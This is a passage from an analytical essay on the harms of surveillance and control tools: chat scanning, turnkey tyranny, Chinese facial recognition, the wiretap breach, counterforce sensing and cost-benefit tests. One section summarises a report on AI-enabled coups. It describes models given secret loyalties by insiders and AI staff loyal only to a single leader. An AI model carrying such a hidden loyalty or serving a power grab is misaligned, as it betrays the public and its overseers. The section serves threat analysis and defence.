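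Accuracy matters most for new images and grooming, which can't be checked against a list of known material. More than 600 scientists told the negotiators that nobody can yet build a detector for these with an error rate below a few per cent, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a service that scanned a billion messages a day would wrongly flag about 10 million. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of known abuse images, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions and thinks it would be a mistake to search only suspects when there is so much abuse. Its case for scanning is strongest for known images, which a digital fingerprint can match much more reliably.

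The exclusion of encrypted messages could still be removed. On 2 December, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reported that Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German lawyers' association fears that this would allow services to scan messages on the phone before encrypting them. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that governments were apparently considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team. O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation has urged Ireland to reach an agreement without delay. The final round of talks is due on 8 December.

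### Who chooses the question

Both disputes concern the same weakness. Cryptography can limit who learns the answer to a search, but it doesn't determine who chooses what to search for. A system could find everyone who owns a banned book without revealing anything about anyone else, and fully meet the technical requirements. Trask and colleagues accept this, writing that one must always ask for whom an information flow is "ideal", since its designers and the people whose data it uses may want very different things.

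In 2009 the Chinese government ordered manufacturers to supply a program called Green Dam with every new personal computer. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but Abelson and colleagues note that it also searched for and reported phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement. The government postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect, and then kept it only for places such as schools and internet cafés.

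Privacy tools could even make such searches more common. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and Abelson and colleagues regard high costs as one way democracies protect people from needless searches. A cheap search that nobody notices removes that protection, and the public may object less to it because it reveals so little about most people.

The best reply is to protect the search rules in the same way as the search results. The operators could publish a fingerprint of the rules and prove after each search that they had followed them. To change the rules, they would need the agreement of several keyholders who answer to different institutions or, better, to rival states. A compulsory delay and a public notice before any change would give people time to object. These measures could stop an official from quietly adding a name to a list, but they would not stop a legislature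 from ordering its own country's keyholders to cooperate.

Designers can also build monitoring tools that are hard to repurpose. Nobody can retrain a bomb-sniffing dog overnight to find pamphlets, and a machine that compares two warheads can't search for dissidents, but a general-purpose scanner on a phone may need only a software update to look for something new. Physical limits are more reassuring than a promise not to misuse a tool, because they don't depend on who is in power.

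These replies work best when the question is narrow and rarely changes, and when rivals want it answered. Whether an object is a real warhead meets all three conditions, and whether a DNA order contains part of a known pathogen comes fairly close. A system meant to protect against every future black ball does not meet them, because its operators would have to be able to add a new weapon to the list of things it detects within days of the weapon's discovery. The delays and approvals that stop them from adding a banned book would also slow them down in adding a weapon.

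## Dangers that the tools themselves create

Operators who can quickly add a new weapon to a search can just as quickly add a banned political party. A golden ball can therefore turn grey, doing serious harm as well as good, or possibly even black. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is based on deaths and lost output, so most tyrannies would not meet it, however cruel they were. But his stricter version of the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns existential catastrophe, which includes severe and permanent damage to humanity's potential. Under that version, a technology that made a tyranny permanent might count as a black ball.

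### A tyranny ready to switch on

Turnkey totalitarianism is the danger that a despot could take over a working control system that was built for good ends. The phrase became widely known in 2012, when William Binney, a former National Security Agency official, used it about the agency's surveillance. A new despot normally has to recruit informers and compile files, which takes years and gives opponents time to organize or leave. If the previous government has already made everyone wear a camera around their neck, the despot only has to change what the software looks for.

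Bostrom says that better social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. In a democracy, an intolerant majority could use it to find people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of life, who are now protected by anonymity. Even without any abuse, people who thought that everything they said was on the record might become more guarded and conventional.

In a footnote, he considers a much worse possibility. Rulers today would rarely gain from killing a large part of their own population, because it would spark revolts and wreck the economy. An AI police force that reliably crushed resistance, together with robots that replaced workers, would remove both restraints, and a few such regimes could together reach his threshold for devastation. But he adds that the same machines would probably weaken the motive, because a ruler with that police force could stay in power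 without mass killing, and a rich automated economy could support everyone cheaply. This is only partly comforting, because it assumes that rulers kill to keep power or resources, and some have killed for an ideology.

### Whether a tyranny could last

In an extract from his chapter on the totalitarian threat, published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan examines what would make such a regime permanent. He notes that totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. Hitler's fell to foreign armies in less than thirteen years, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was by accident, future totalitarians could learn from history and stay in power much longer.

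He thinks succession is the weak point of a totalitarian regime. Every ruler dies, and the next one may not believe in the system. While freer countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. Technologies other than surveillance could help a regime with this problem. Life extension would postpone the succession, and genetic screening for personality might let a regime breed people for obedience. Under a totalitarian world government, there would also be no freer countries for future leaders to learn about.

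On this account, surveillance alone is less dangerous than surveillance combined with a single world authority. This is a difficulty for Bostrom, who thinks protecting against some vulnerabilities would require both. He acknowledges the problem, warning that a world government would be a single point of failure. A world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

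In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His chapter lowers the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but he seems right that fewer countries would mean a higher risk, because a captured government is much easier to remove or escape when there are other governments.

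He also worries that "overblown doomsday worries" will become the excuse for world government, and he says few past problems were as intolerable as people thought. This is a good warning about ordinary problems, but it doesn't help much with a black ball, which would by definition be as bad as people feared. North Korea is also a difficulty for his theory of succession, because its ruling family has passed on power twice even though the country borders a much richer and freer South Korea. A sealed-off tyranny may be able to last for generations without any new technology.

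*The totalitarian threat* has influenced later work. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there is some chance that advanced AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber warfare will soon make stable totalitarianism possible. It also says that stable totalitarianism seems less likely than some other global catastrophes.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

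*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence, from facial recognition in China, on whether such tools strengthen an existing regime. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records and a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software. About one in seven of these firms had won contracts from police or other security agencies, 28,023 in total. One city's police ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

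When unrest in a prefecture, which is roughly a city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation, local security agencies' purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because governments buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the technology seem to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people elsewhere join in. The researchers estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would normally produce, then checked whether the weather mattered less where the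 police already had a lot of facial recognition.

An extra standard deviation of police facial recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both software and cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Nor did facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the real cause was a competent local government that liked new technology.

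The result is fairly uncertain. With all the researchers' controls included, their published figures are compatible with a reduction of about 2 to 54 per cent. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so police forces that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI. The study still provides evidence that governments can use recognition software to suppress protest, but it does not show that the software makes a regime permanent.

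It also found that repression helps to pay for the technology. Two years after winning their first security contract in a restless area, firms had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A tool that one government buys to control its citizens can therefore become cheaper and better for other governments.

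### Seizing power with fewer people

Even a well-equipped despot needs people to obey orders. According to work cited by Bostrom, the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

AI could remove this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power without winning over many soldiers or officials. It describes three ways AI could make this easier. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company might give a model a secret loyalty that would persist after an army or a ministry had started to rely on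 it. Or a few people might have sole access to a system that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the report relies on reasoning about how power works rather than on cases. Most soldiers and police are still human, and an AI system cannot occupy a television station by itself. But intelligence work needs fewer people, so automation matters most there for a control system. The earlier estimate for the High-tech Panopticon was 170,000 officers reviewing alerts, many of whom could refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. More accurate software would spare innocent people and save money, but it would also leave fewer officers who could refuse.

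Controls on access to AI can also create the third danger. If a company limits its strongest model to a small group of approved users, it keeps the model away from terrorists but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. The report recommends that several independent bodies have access to the most powerful systems, that outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup. A legislature or court could then use a model as good as the president's. Giving more people access would increase the risk of a leak, but this seems acceptable if the additional users are few and careful.

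### New purposes and uninvited users

Even a government that isn't despotic can use a tool beyond its original purpose. Singapore introduced a contact-tracing system called TraceTogether in 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In June a minister said the government would use the data purely for contact tracing. The following January, when nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. It emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime.

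This case shows how data collected for one purpose comes to be used for others. The data already existed, the general criminal law already let police demand evidence, and each new use was easy to defend. The case was mild, since nobody built a tyranny and many people would want the police to solve a murder. But people who feel misled may refuse to join the next system, which is dangerous if that system is meant to stop a worse pandemic. Singapore would have done better to pass the restriction before asking people to join.

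Bostrom suggests that society as a whole might similarly drift into near-total surveillance without any shock, because each step is convenient or profitable, or helps to prevent something that outrages the public, such as child abuse. One more step could then turn that surveillance into the Panopticon.

Outsiders can also take over a system, or read what it has collected. Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretapping. In 2024, US officials discovered that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that American law enforcement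 had requested under court orders. China denied involvement.

The last item is the most relevant to surveillance. A foreign government that can see whom the FBI is wiretapping may learn which of its spies the FBI has found. Records kept for legitimate investigations thus gave an adversary something more to steal. In December, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, although the FBI had long complained that encryption hindered its investigations.

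A universal system would be a far more valuable target for intruders, who could use it to blackmail politicians, follow soldiers or warn a plotter. Controls that can stop things happening carry an additional risk. For example, somebody who captured a remote off-switch for AI chips could shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Designers can limit the damage by collecting less data, deleting it sooner and keeping it in separate places, but this makes the system somewhat less effective, since a search is more useful when it covers everything.

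### Finding hidden missiles

Monitoring between states can cause a different kind of harm by helping one side plan a "safe first strike". States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate weapons are making hardening less effective, and better sensors are doing the same to hiding.

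A small improvement in sensors can make a large difference once they are already good. Suppose an attacker destroys every launcher it finds and has the same independent chance of finding each one:

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | under 0.1% | practically zero |
| 90% | 12% | practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | under 0.01% |
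| 99% | 82% | 13% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why states with small arsenals have the most to fear. A state with 20 launchers might respond by building more of them, or by planning to fire at the first warning. Either response could make an accidental war more likely. This risk exists even if the potential attacker doesn't want a war, as long as its rival believes the attacker could win one.

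Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and avoid reducing its own. This advice might make sense for one country, but if several nuclear states followed it, each would have more reason to fear the others.

Critics doubt that the balance has shifted so far. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. According to a letter published by the American Physical Society, Lieber and Press track the progress of seekers without comparing it with that of hiders. Hiders could use a wider variety of platforms, jam networks of sensors or attack satellites. Both objections are strong against the claim that a new era has arrived, but they offer less reassurance to a country with a few mobile launchers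 and no submarines. Attacking satellites would also be dangerous in a crisis.

Arms control is difficult because information about where missiles are is useful to both inspectors and attackers. Coe and Vaynman described a similar trade-off for inspections. Delaying the release of satellite images could ease this problem, because an inspector needs to count launchers but an attacker needs to know their current locations. If a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, an image that is one hour old leaves about 5,000 square kilometres to search. States could agree to share only images that were a day old. This works for images that an independent body collects and releases, but it doesn't stop a state with its own satellites from viewing its own images immediately.

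Domestic surveillance can also make war more likely. Bostrom thinks that strengthening it is at least as likely to worsen a "safe first strike" problem as to ease it, unless states also get a reliable way to settle their disputes. One reason is that surveillance can protect a government from opposition to a war it has started. In Moscow, police have used facial recognition in the metro to detain people who protested against the invasion of Ukraine. A ruler who doesn't have to worry about protest has one less reason to avoid a war, though no one can say whether freer protest would have changed Russian policy.

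### Trusting a weak control

A control can do harm simply by working less well than people think. If they trust it, they may allow more of the dangerous activity, or remove other protections. Suppose it stops a fraction q of accidents or attacks, and people respond by doing m times as much of the activity. The risk then changes by a factor of:

m × (1 − q)

A government that believed a screening system stopped 99 per cent of misuse might let ten times as many laboratories work with a dangerous technique, expecting the risk to fall to a tenth of its old level. If the system really stopped only 80 per cent, the risk would double. The world would have been safer without the system, because the government would have kept the number of laboratories low. With ten times the activity, a control has to stop at least 90 per cent of misuse to keep the risk from rising.

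Iraq provides an extreme example of misplaced trust. In the years after the 2003 invasion, its government spent tens of millions of dollars on hand-held bomb detectors from a British company. The detectors were fakes with no working parts. Police at checkpoints in Baghdad used them instead of slower searches, and waved through vehicles they might otherwise have searched. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq in 2010, and a British court sent the seller, James McCormick, to prison in 2013. Some Iraqi police kept using the detectors until 2016, when the prime minister ordered them to stop after a bombing in Baghdad killed about 300 people.

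Most weak controls are honest mistakes, which are harder to expose than fraud. When attacks are very rare, a useless system and an excellent one can both go years without visibly failing. Officials who have spent a lot on a system may not want to test it, and a company that sells one has even less reason to publish its failures. The best remedy is regular testing by outsiders who try to defeat the system. A cautious government would also base the amount of dangerous activity it allows on the worst results those tests make plausible, not on the seller's average result.

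A control that gives false assurance can still be better than none. In the example, a system that stopped 80 per cent of misuse would have cut the risk by four-fifths if the number of laboratories had stayed the same. The harm came from allowing more laboratories before anyone had established how well the system worked. Governments could make the same mistake with AI, for instance by permitting much larger training runs because they trusted a chip-monitoring system that nobody had seriously tried to cheat.

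### Building early and keeping the key

Bostrom offers two replies to the fear of tyranny. The first is that a well-intentioned project, begun in calm times, might pre-empt a more dangerous one that a frightened government would otherwise build in a crisis. This could lower the total risk of tyranny.

Governments do reach for control after a shock. The Chinese security agencies bought most heavily in the quarter just after unrest. But having a careful system doesn't necessarily stop a government from adopting a panicked one. Congress created a careful system in 1978, a fairly calm period, after investigations had revealed that American agencies spied on political activists. It required the government to get warrants from a special court for national security wiretaps. In October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, President Bush secretly authorized the National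 Security Agency to bypass the court. The bulk collection of telephone records began as part of this programme.

The older system still had some value, because the government could bring surveillance back under the court. By 2006 the court was supervising the collection of telephone records, though it approved the collection, which continued until Congress ended it in 2015. The 1978 law may also be a poor test of Bostrom's reply, because it restricted surveillance without providing the powerful new capability he has in mind. A government that already had that capability might have felt less need to improvise, but it might also have abused it more easily.

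Some illustrative numbers show what the reply requires. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis in which the government builds a panic system, and a 20 per cent chance that such a system leads to tyranny. The total risk of tyranny is then 6 per cent. Suppose also that a careful system has a 3 per cent risk of its own. If it fully replaces the panic system, the total falls to 3 per cent. But if the government expands the careful system in a crisis, and the expanded version has a 15 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, the total rises to about 7.4 per cent. The careful system reduces the total risk only if its expanded version has a chance of about 10 per cent or less of leading to tyranny. Its rules therefore have to hold in a crisis, when fear makes them hardest to defend.

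Bostrom also considers building the system early and keeping it on standby, in case the lead time is very short. A government would install the equipment but not use it fully until an emergency. He accepts that this would bring some of the harms of actual surveillance and could make oppression more likely. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police may activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would remain available to anyone who later wanted to misuse them.

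The longer the system exists before it is needed, the more governments will inherit it. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a government willing to abuse it takes office, the chance that this happens at least once in 50 years is 22 per cent. If the chance that a black ball makes the system necessary is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over the same period is only about 5 per cent. On these numbers, a government willing to abuse the system is about four times as likely to take office as a black ball is to make the system necessary. The system could still be worth having if the black ball would do much more damage than such a government.

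Standby has practical problems as well. Staff who never operate a system lose their skills, and software that has never been used on a whole population may produce an unmanageable number of false alarms on its first day. Realistic exercises would help, but they would require switching the system on. Safeguards such as structured transparency, which Bostrom recommends, could require several independent people to approve activation. But if they had only a few hours to decide, there would be pressure to reduce their number or let one official act alone.

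People would also have no way to tell whether a camera in their living room was off. A physical shutter would reassure them, but a plotter could keep it closed. Standby makes more sense for narrow powers. A government could prepare a law suspending sales of DNA synthesizers for 30 days, or an agreement with suppliers to stop making a particular sequence. Neither could help it find dissidents, and suppliers could rehearse both without watching anybody.

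### The net test

The second reply is that even if a control system makes tyranny more likely, the added risk may be worth bearing for the protection. This is true in principle, and the condition is simple:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > rise in the chance of tyranny × loss from tyranny

Suppose a system lowers the chance of catastrophe over some period from 10 to 4 per cent, and that tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the system reduces the expected loss by 6. If it also raises the chance of tyranny from 1 to 5 per cent, it adds 2 to the expected loss and is still beneficial overall. If it raises that chance to 15 per cent, it adds 7 and is harmful overall. The system breaks even when the chance of tyranny rises to 13 per cent.

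The result depends heavily on how bad tyranny is and how well the system works:

| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of tyranny, if tyranny is half as bad | If equally bad | If twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 12 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| 2 points | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |

If false assurance leads officials to expect a fall of 6 points but the system delivers only 2, the benefit just offsets the rise in the chance of tyranny from 1 to 5 per cent, instead of comfortably outweighing it.

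"Half as bad" may also be too generous to the system. A disaster that just met Bostrom's threshold, by killing 15 per cent of humanity, would leave most people alive and able to rebuild, while a permanent tyranny would leave nobody free to do so. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a permanent dystopia could be as bad as extinction. Anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future might therefore count a permanent tyranny as much worse than such a disaster. "Half as bad" is a natural assumption if the catastrophe is human extinction and the tyranny would end after a few decades, so the figures for tyranny ought to separate regimes that would probably fall from those that probably wouldn't.

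Caplan's guesses would make world government hard to justify. He puts the chance of tyranny at 5 per cent overall and 25 per cent under a single world state, a rise of 20 points. Even if tyranny were only half as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would have to fall by more than 10 points to compensate, which is impossible if it was 10 per cent to begin with. But his figures cover a thousand years, and over that period a vulnerable world without global governance might face a risk much larger than 10 per cent. The comparison can therefore favour either side, depending on whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

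The sum should also include a possible increase in the risk of war. If better surveillance or sensors made a war as bad as the catastrophe 3 percentage points more likely, the system that gained 6 units and lost 2 through tyranny would lose another 3 and pass with a net gain of only 1 unit. Losses that are certain, such as money, privacy and the arrest of innocent people, would reduce that gain further.

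A tool should be compared with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. Suppose that vaccines, filters and DNA screening could together cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent with hardly any effect on the chance of tyranny. Universal surveillance that cut it to 4 per cent would then be only 2 points better. If tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the largest acceptable rise in the chance of tyranny would fall from 12 points to 4. A narrow tool, by contrast, can be justified even if its benefit is small. If DNA screening cuts the chance of catastrophe by half a point and raises the chance of tyranny by a hundredth of a point, it is justified unless tyranny is more than 50 times as bad as catastrophe.

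Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people who know the most about a surveillance system will often be the ones who want to run it. They have reason to overestimate how many plots it will catch and underestimate the risk that a later government will abuse it. An independent body could at least measure and publish the miss rate, but the chance that a future ruler will abuse the system has to be estimated from history and argument. The people most likely to suffer under such a ruler should have a say in that estimate.
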